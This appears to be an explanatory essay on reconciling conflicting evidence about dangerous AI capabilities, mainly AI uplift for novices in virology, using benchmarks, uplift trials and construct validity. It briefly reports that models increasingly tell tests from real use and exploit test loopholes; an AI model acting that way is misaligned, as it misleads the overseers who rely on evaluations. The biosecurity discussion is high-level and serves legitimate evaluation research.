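# Apparent conflicts between kinds of evidence about dangerous AI capabilities

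## Four kinds of evidence and what each one tests

AI models have scored as well as human experts on written tests of virology laboratory problems. In a laboratory trial, novices who could consult such models did not clearly outperform novices who could not.

Both results bear on the worry that a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might help someone make a biological weapon. People have similar worries about cyberattacks and about AI systems that carry out AI research. Companies, government institutes and academics test models for these dangerous capabilities. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's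 AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York and California have passed laws that require developers to report their evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

An official who faces two conflicting results often doesn't have to choose which study to trust, because the studies measured different things. Knowing how people produce each kind of evidence helps her tell when this is the case.

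### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A researcher sends each question to the model, collects the reply and scores it. The model has no tools and no human user, a condition that goes by the name of bare model. (Researchers also speak of "agent benchmarks", in which the model does have tools. Those are agentic tests and work differently.)

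*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines GSM8K, a well-known benchmark intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer grade-school word problems, and a reply counts as correct if it exactly matches the answer key. A score of 45% means that the replies matched the key on 45% of these questions, under this prompt and this scoring rule. Any broader claim is an inference, and the choice of questions can make that inference unreliable. For example, mathematics exams for students without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

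### Agentic tests

An agentic test measures whether a model can reach a goal by taking actions. Engineers put the model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser, some memory, and often repeated attempts. The model gets a goal and proposes a step. The scaffold carries out the step and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or uses up its budget. A program or a human grader then checks whether the model reached the goal. In one such test, models had to make purchases on a mock shopping website, following requests that researchers had collected from real people.

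The success rate depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the number of attempts alone can change it substantially. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 10% and 65% figures are both correct, and which one matters depends on whether an attacker could try ten times and recognize a success.

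Some agentic results measure tasks by how long they would take a human. Bengio and colleagues say that at the start of 2026, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Because the figure tripled in a year, it should be reported with a date. They also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Exploiting a loophole can raise a score above the model's real ability, while a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can score below its ability.

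### Uplift trials

An uplift trial is an experiment on people. Researchers recruit participants, usually assign them at random to work with the model or without it, set everyone the same task, and compare the groups. Uplift is the difference. If 30% of the people with the model finish the task and 20% of the others do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. (The name is optimistic, since some trials find that people do no better with the model.)

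Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists with experience of such trials and discussed 16 studies with them, six of which concerned biology. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or working professionals, whose motives and skills differ. Trials also differ in whether the comparison group has web search, other software or a human expert. A 10-point uplift over people with web search is therefore a different finding from a 10-point uplift over people with an expert's help.

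The task in a trial is usually only one of many routes to a weapon, and one of the specialists warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Unlike a benchmark, though, a trial provides an estimate of the difference a specific model made for specific people on a specific task at one point in time.

### Misuse reports

A misuse report describes how real people used a deployed system to cause harm, or tried to. Most come from the companies that run the systems. Their staff watch for suspicious accounts, work out what each user was trying to do and how far the attempt got, and sometimes publish the case. Other reports come from security firms and victims.

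Misuse reports are more realistic than any experiment because they involve real attackers trying to get past real safeguards (refusal training, classifiers, access limits and monitoring). But they are weak as statistics. They count only the cases that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many people tried. A count of zero might mean that the safeguards held or that the monitoring missed everything. There is also no control group, so readers cannot tell whether an attacker would have succeeded without the model. Bengio and colleagues report, based on AI companies' own analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. They also find that harm from scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are scarce.

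### Constructs, and where the idea comes from

A construct is what a test's makers want to measure, as opposed to the score the test produces. In the virology case, the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The construct might be knowledge of virology, skill at diagnosing failed experiments, or the ability to get a beginner through a dangerous procedure, and one percentage cannot be equally good evidence for all of these. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the construct.

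Psychologists worked this out because they had to measure things that nobody can see. American schools, hospitals and employers took up psychological tests in large numbers around the Second World War, and in 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee, chaired by Lee Cronbach, to write standards for them. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) traces the modern notion of construct validity to that committee's work and examines Cronbach's encounter with the personality psychologist Gordon Allport. An early draft of the committee's report had criticized Allport's Study of Values, a questionnaire meant to identify, among other types, rational pursuers of truth, but whose questions established only that a person approved of reason in principle. The committee dropped the example after Allport complained, but the problem it illustrated remained.

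*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that people can come to trust a test without a perfect standard to compare it with, if it fits into a growing body of results. One of its examples is the thermometer, which people could at first check only against their unreliable sense of touch. They came to trust it because its readings were more regular, observers agreed on them, and a theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. This matters for dangerous capabilities because no one can responsibly run the final check.

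They write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support one conclusion but not another. The American professional standards for testing now define validity similarly. Shepard (2016) explains that, under this definition, validity depends on whether evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use, with interpretation and use treated as one idea.

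Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*, using the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It takes a small inference to claim from this result that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and a much larger one to claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. A test that fails to support the broader claim may still support a narrower one.

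A construct mismatch occurs when no one notices that two seemingly conflicting results measure different things, or that a single result doesn't measure what the decision depends on.

### How often the link is weak

The largest survey of the question is by Bean and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from the field's main conferences to 522 candidates, which 29 expert reviewers cut to 445 benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty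 estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real difference between two models from luck. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

These figures cover only what authors wrote down, and a benchmark may still be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The sample also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, which matter a good deal for dangerous capabilities. In most cases a single primary reviewer coded each paper, and when two people did, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Still, readers have no good reason to assume that someone has already checked the link for an unfamiliar benchmark.

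*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did some of that checking directly by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests, a model that ranks near the top on one should rank near the top on the other. Among benchmarks for refusal, for social bias and for detecting unsafe content, the rankings often bore little relation to each other, and some ran in opposite directions. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed well, but benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as benchmarks with the same label, which suggests that the two labels do not refer to separate abilities.

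Desai and colleagues found that, in a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. They also looked at individual questions, such as one in BBQ, a widely used test of bias. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no way to know. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

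Weak agreement between tests does not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues allow that a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. Their study also gives no error rate for tests of virology or hacking. Cronbach and Meehl had already recognized that when two tests of a supposedly single construct disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the construct.

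### When two results contradict each other

Asking which of two results is right makes sense only if they disagree. What a result measures depends on five things: the system (model and scaffold), the person using it, the safeguards, the task and outcome, and the comparator (whatever the result is measured against). For the four kinds of evidence, these are typically as follows.

| | System | Person | Safeguards | Task and outcome | Comparator |
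|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Bare model | None | Vary; a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer | Questions; share correct | Often none, sometimes human scores |
| Agentic test | Model and scaffold | None | Vary; testers may switch some off | A goal to reach; share of successes | Often none, sometimes human working time |
| Uplift trial | Model, often in a chat window | Recruited volunteers | Whatever the researchers arrange | A set task; share who complete it | People without the model |
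| Misuse report | Released product | A real adversary | All those in force | Whatever the adversary attempted | None |

Write S for the system, P for the person, G for the safeguards, T for the task and outcome, and C for the comparator. Let r be the reported number and s its standard error, the usual measure of how far r would wander if the researchers repeated the study with a fresh sample. Two independent results, 1 and 2, contradict each other only if both of these conditions hold:

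(S₁, P₁, G₁, T₁, C₁) = (S₂, P₂, G₂, T₂, C₂)

|r₁ − r₂| > 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

The first condition requires all five particulars to match, and the second requires a gap larger than sampling error would usually produce. The 1.96 threshold is a convention. If two studies measure the same quantity, chance alone will produce a gap above this threshold about one time in twenty.

In an invented example, a model answers 45% of the questions on a laboratory-skills benchmark correctly. Novices who attempt a laboratory procedure succeed 5% of the time without the model and 6% of the time with it. All three figures are exact, with no sampling error. Headlines could describe the model as getting nearly half of a hard test right or as adding one percentage point to novices' success rate. The benchmark and the novice trial differ in system (a bare model versus a model in a chat window), person, task and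 comparator, so the first condition fails and the results do not contradict each other.

The figures could be consistent, because a large gain on the benchmark can be real and still barely change the trial result. Of every 100 novices, 95 fail without the model. For the model to turn one of those failures into a success, the novice has to ask about the actual problem, the model has to answer correctly, the novice has to understand and believe the answer, and the novice then has to carry it out correctly. If these steps have invented probabilities of 40%, 45%, 30% and 20%, their product is 0.0108. Multiplied by 95, that gives about one extra success, which raises the success rate from 5% to about 6%. Doubling the benchmark score from 45% to 90%, with the other probabilities unchanged, raises the trial result only to about 7%. A better chat interface or more practiced users could also multiply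 the uplift without changing the benchmark score.

Sampling error matters again once the figures are estimates. A trial of 110 people, the median size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, has 55 in each group if the split is even. With success rates near 5%, the margin of error on the uplift is roughly 8 or 9 points either way, so a result of one point is compatible with either no effect or a doubling of the success rate. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group. Suppose a second trial, with the same five particulars, found an uplift of 12 points. With 55 people per group in both trials, the 11-point gap between them would be within sampling error. With 1,000 per group, the results would contradict each other, and at least one trial would contain a mistake.

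The weak point of this test is the word "match". No two trials use the same people, so if conditions had to be identical, no disagreement in the field would count as real, and anyone could explain away an unwelcome result. Two particulars should therefore count as matching unless someone can name a difference and give a reason to think it affects the result. Such differences are sometimes hard to spot, because a model can change while keeping the same name, and people labelled "novices" can differ in their experience with AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, after his team had started to design a study, a publicly available model began to refuse many more requests, apparently after an update. Another thought that complete beginners with AI would gain little from it, but that the same people might do well after six months of practice.

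Two results can also be compatible even when the conclusions people draw from them conflict. In the example, it is true both that the model scores 45% and that the uplift is one point. The claim that the model makes novices dangerous goes beyond these results, and the trial is evidence against it, at least for the procedure and novices tested.

Under a hypothetical AI treaty, states agree to restrict any model that passes a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a duty begins to apply. One state says a model has passed it and produces a benchmark score, and another denies it and produces an uplift trial. An adjudicator would first have to decide what threat the treaty names, including who has the model, with which tools and safeguards, for what act, and compared with what. (Thresholds now in use differ on how much of this they specify.) She would then have to decide whether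 either study measured that threat and, if neither did, how far to extrapolate from the one that came closer. She would have to choose between the studies only if both measured the threat and their results differed by more than sampling error. She would also need a rule for the burden of proof. Cronbach and Meehl put it on the test's proponent, who must show that the test works before a practitioner uses it. That rule is prudent in a clinic, but under a treaty against catastrophic misuse it would let a developer proceed for as long as the tests remained poor. The states that drafted the treaty would have to say whether they wanted that.

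## Virology: expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial that found no clear benefit

The five particulars are easiest to compare in virology, because researchers have studied largely the same mid-2025 models with a written test, a computer-based trial and a laboratory trial. Models helped novices a great deal in the computer-based trial but did not clearly help them in the laboratory trial.

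### A test about failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from April 2025, has 322 questions. The questions describe virology experiments, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit that developed the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

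Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe a strictly graded format in which each question comes with four to ten statements and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who flipped a coin for each of five statements would get the whole question right about 3% of the time. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions from their own specialties, and o3 did better than 94% of them on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, could also beat the median virologist, but the test that showed this came out more than a year later.

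The answer key records what a few experts agreed on, so these scores measure agreement with expert consensus and don't mean that o3 knows twice as much virology as a virologist. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the knowledge of many specialists, while each virologist has mainly their own. The researchers also noticed questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it is hard to know which answer is right. The human comparison is a little artificial, too. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the web but not ask a colleague, though virologists often do so when an experiment fails.

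The bigger question for biosecurity is whether a beginner could use such advice. Someone with no training might not know enough to ask about a failed experiment. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but answers that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help. That claim was a conjecture when the test came out.

### Novices at a computer

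Zhang and colleagues recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, took written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one coding task each, either with or without models. Everyone had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest task, and those with models could consult several at once.

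The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which is not the same as a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. Without models, the novices' accuracy was about 5%, so their odds were:

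0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, and converting these back to a probability gives:

0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models had an accuracy of "over 17%". That is about three and a half times the accuracy of novices without models, which is still a large gain.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet, not far above what guessing would give, and 27.7% with models. The expert score in this study was 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on a test about handling human pathogens (41.3% against 31.0%). In all, they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices somewhat, because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions and the experts had at most 30.

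Models alone often scored higher than novices using models, so the novices evidently didn't make full use of the models' ability. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many fields, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that exam online, so the result is hard to interpret.

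Models gave novices no advantage on a long task that involved designing a multi-step virology protocol. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Even so, of the eight sets of tasks, this one seems the closest in subject to the laboratory trial, and the models' advantage disappeared on it even though it involved no laboratory work.

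The study's main weakness is that only ten people took its written tests, which covered more than 200 questions. Some of them may have had experience evaluating language models, and a different ten people might be noticeably better or worse at working with a chatbot.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in how to use language models before the researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with both the internet and models, and 76 to a group with the internet only. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour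 sessions.

The participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedure to follow and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues call three of the tasks the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Together these model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up task on measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task on measuring RNA. The scientists who checked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

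Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models. Those with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. They did slightly worse in DNA assembly, with a success rate of 16% compared with 18%.

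The models in this trial had no safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. A model may still refuse a request without them, but blocked answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor result. In the computer-based trial the usual safeguards were in place, and in 89.6% of cases Zhang and colleagues saw no indication that participants had found them hard to get past. (That is weaker than a measurement of how often safeguards stopped someone, since participants may simply not have mentioned it.)

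| | Virology Capabilities Test | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Bare models, including o3 | Several chat models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Chat models from the same three companies, with newer ones added during the trial |
| Person | None | 10 novices for written tests, 47 for coding tasks | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Safeguards | Those of the public models | Those of the public models | Safety classifiers off |
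| Task and outcome | Questions about failed experiments; share answered fully correctly | Eight sets of written and coding tasks; accuracy | Three laboratory tasks; share of people who completed all three |
| Comparator | Virologists with the internet, working alone | Novices with the internet only, and experts on some tests | Novices with the internet only |
| Result | 43.8% (o3) against 22.1% | Over 17% against about 5% | 5.2% against 6.6% |

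### What the differences explain

The difficulty of teaching manual skills through text explains at most part of the disappointing laboratory result. There is some evidence that it mattered, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But the models seem to have helped most with growing cells without contaminating them, a classic example of a skill that people learn by doing. They failed to help with DNA assembly, much of which consists of choosing the right sequences and materials on a screen. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

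The models' advice was sometimes bad, even though o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The reason may be that the test covered different topics. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, which include growing cells and assembling DNA, so two of the laboratory trial's three core tasks fall largely outside what o3's 43.8% score covers. The molecular biology test in the computer-based trial is a closer match for DNA assembly, and novices with models scored lower than experts on it. That result would have been a better predictor of the laboratory outcome, though it came from only ten people.

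Novices also have trouble asking for help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and written the question. Novices in the computer-based trial could copy that question into a chatbot, but they still scored only 27.7%, compared with 43.8% for o3 alone. The two figures come from different studies, and participants did not always use o3, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much novice users lower the score. Laboratory participants had no question to copy, so someone whose cells were dying had to notice that something was wrong and decide what to tell the model. More than two thirds of the questions on the virology test include an image, but 40% of the laboratory participants with access to models never uploaded one.

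Among participants who had models, neither heavier use nor more images clearly predicted success at growing cells. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether using the models more would have helped, and people who struggle may ask for more help, which would hide a benefit. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping them, while those without models became more confident that models would have helped.

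Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, defends the core sequence as the main measure because someone who fails at one of the three tasks cannot make a virus. That is sensible if the worry is a finished weapon, but so few people complete the sequence that the measure is poor at detecting a small benefit. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate of 6%, one or two lucky participants can change which group comes out ahead.

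Hong and colleagues therefore also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22, but these steps are not independent, since a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four. The results are better summarized by their statistical analysis, which estimated for each task a probability of between 81% and 96% that the models helped people get further. Getting further does not mean succeeding, but it does suggest that some participants might have finished if they had had more than eight weeks, a limit that a real attacker would not face.

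### How much the trial can rule out

The studies measured different things, and the laboratory result is also imprecise. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. The actual rates were far lower, and at those rates they estimated the trial's power to detect an odds ratio of 2 at about 36%. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%, so the trial would probably have missed a near doubling in the share of novices who finished. For an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, the power was 73%.

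Because the core sequence alone provides so little information, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same method gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio for the core sequence is 0.79, meaning that novices with access succeeded less often. The combined estimate is above 1 because the method assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar, so the better results for cell growth and virus production raise the estimates for the other tasks. The assumption is reasonable, but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and readers who doubt that the tasks are alike should give it less weight.

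Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, AI access had a clearer benefit in growing cells. 80% of those with access succeeded, compared with 62% of those without (P = 0.025). This is the only statistically significant difference in success on any task. However, the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for the number of them, and this one leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

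Could chance explain the whole gap between the two trials? The test from the previous section can give a rough answer. Odds ratios have to go in as logarithms. The computer-based trial's 4.16 becomes 1.43, with a standard error of about 0.24. The odds ratio for the laboratory trial's core sequence is 0.78, which becomes −0.25, with a standard error of about 0.69. The gap and the threshold are then:

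|1.43 − (−0.25)| = 1.68

1.96 × √(0.24² + 0.69²) ≈ 1.43

The gap is larger than the threshold, so sampling error probably does not explain all of it. Models probably did help novices less in the laboratory than at the computer, and differences in task, outcome and participants may explain why. The calculation is crude because it is based on nine people who finished. The size of the laboratory effect is also very uncertain. The interval around the 0.78 estimate runs from about 0.2 to 3, so the models could have sharply reduced the success rate through bad advice, had no effect, or nearly tripled it.

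The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for people like these, using these models for eight weeks, but it cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. Saying that it showed "no uplift" or that it is uninformative therefore claims too much. Whether a modest benefit matters depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success would do, and neither trial addresses those questions.

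The trial may also overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants were given materials and a working laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A real novice would have to obtain the materials and laboratory and carry out the tasks as a single project, so even 5% probably overstates how many could succeed alone. But participants could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for advice. In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors warns that such trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world, because many people are slow to learn how to use them and other developers can take months to build good tools on top of a new model.

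### What the forecasters expected

The gap between the trial's result and what people had predicted is useful evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The survey began around the end of the trial, but respondents answered before they could know the results. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet only, and 27% with models as well.

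Both forecasts were too high, but only the one for novices with models was clearly wrong. Four of the 77 novices with models succeeded, so their true success rate is plausibly between about 2% and 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. Five of the 76 novices with only the internet succeeded, which gives a plausible range of about 3% to 14% and includes the forecast of 12%. The trial's designers had overestimated the rate for novices with models by even more when they planned for 40.4%.

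The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% for superforecasters. They seem mainly to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner, rather than overestimated AI, because their forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI of any group for which the medians are available. Their second median is only a third higher than their first, while the superforecasters' is double. The survey included only 17 virologists, so this explanation is tentative, and Parry and colleagues describe the differences between groups as noisy.

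Experts in this field often judge informally what an impressive test score would mean in the laboratory. These forecasts are a reason to be wary of that habit, because people whose job is to make such judgments were wrong by a wide margin. Their next forecasts might err in the other direction, and one set of forecasts about one trial is not enough to establish a constant bias that officials could correct for.

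Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. They updated their estimates of the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They evidently thought that the trial measured something relevant to an outbreak, but that most of the risk depends on other things.

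### Trained biologists

The concern extends beyond novices to trained biologists. A model's advice might help someone with a doctorate in biology more than it helps a novice, because the expert already knows how to handle cells and can often tell when a chatbot is wrong. But it might help less because the expert needs less assistance. The laboratory trial doesn't settle this question, and the trials with trained biologists have so far tested written plans.

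OpenAI published an early study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, in January 2024. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about making a biological threat, with and without a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests than the public one. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the same month RAND, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which small teams planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. Plans made with one model were slightly worse than the internet-only plans and those made with the other were slightly better, but neither difference was significant.

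People often cite these two studies together as early evidence that chatbots did not help, but the models they tested had different safeguards. RAND's teams used public models and complained about refusals, so their result concerns what the released products would do for an attacker. OpenAI's result is closer to what GPT-4 could do after someone had removed much of its tendency to refuse. The models in both studies are long out of date, and the studies are now useful mostly as examples of how to design such a trial.

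Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since run its own trials. Zhang and colleagues mention that novices in its trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 made notably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that some earlier trials of this type had only eight to ten participants.

The company later tested people with doctorates. Their scores on a written task about reconstructing a virus were reportedly 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone, according to the model's system card, the technical report published with its release. In a 2026 trial with 33 people, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores were reportedly 0.64 with models and 0.37 without, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were reportedly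 not fully workable. A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the outcome, but the company published a result that makes its product look more dangerous.

These trials don't establish whether experts or novices gain more from AI, which would require giving both groups the same task and the same models. Trained biologists clearly benefited, while the benefit for undergraduates was unclear, but the biologists wrote plans with newer models and the undergraduates worked at a bench. In a trial where novices also worked at a computer, their accuracy rose by a factor of three and a half, while the biologists' scores rose by a factor of two at most. That comparison isn't fair either, because a novice who starts at 5% can triple the score and someone who starts at 37% cannot.

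A laboratory trial with trained biologists would help most, but nobody seems to have published one. METR expects such a trial to be considerably harder to run than the one with novices. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and it is unclear what should count as success in research that nobody has done before. The trial would also need closer supervision, since the participants would be capable of more.

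As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it occupied four people for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes a laboratory trial every six months, with written tests for each new model in between, so that researchers can regularly check whether novices can do more as test scores rise. The plan assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds that the model helps novices, but a company cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

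The 5.2% figure comes from models that are now more than a year old, and no one has repeated the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analyzing sequences, which was one of the things that held novices back in DNA assembly. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters still expected little change, predicting that 7% of novices with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their poor record on the first trial is a reason not to rely on these forecasts.

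## Medical advice: models that diagnose well and users who do not

Novices in the computer-based virology trial often scored below the models they were using, but that trial was small. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for medical advice in a much larger study. It gave ten medical scenarios to three models and to members of the public who could consult those models. On their own, the models named a relevant medical condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without them.

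### The same scenarios with and without a person

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which range from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each describes symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and includes irrelevant details, so the reader has to work out which ones matter. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

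The participants were 1,298 adults living in the UK, tested online between August and October 2024. The researchers published their plan for the human experiment in advance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each person answered up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

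| | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Model alone: picks the right level of care | Model talking to a user: mentions a relevant condition | User's answer: number of relevant conditions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% ± 6.2 | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% ± 6.1 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% ± 5.7 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
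| Control group | – | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Each model answered every scenario 60 times, so sampling error on the model-alone figures is at most about four percentage points either way. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one.

Users of each model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, and none of the three groups differed significantly from the control group. Across all four groups, participants were right 43.0% of the time, plus or minus 2.0 points, where guessing would give 20%. The models alone were good at naming conditions but averaged only 56.3% on the level of care. For Llama 3, the gap between the model alone and its users on the level of care was within sampling error.

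This case isolates the effect of the user unusually well. The models, scenarios, questions and doctors' answers were the same with and without a user, and unlike in virology, a benchmark that covered the wrong topics can't explain the gap. The main reservation is that the researchers added the model-only tests after registering their plan, though a 60-point gap is too large for a convenient choice of analysis to matter much.

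### Where the right answers went missing

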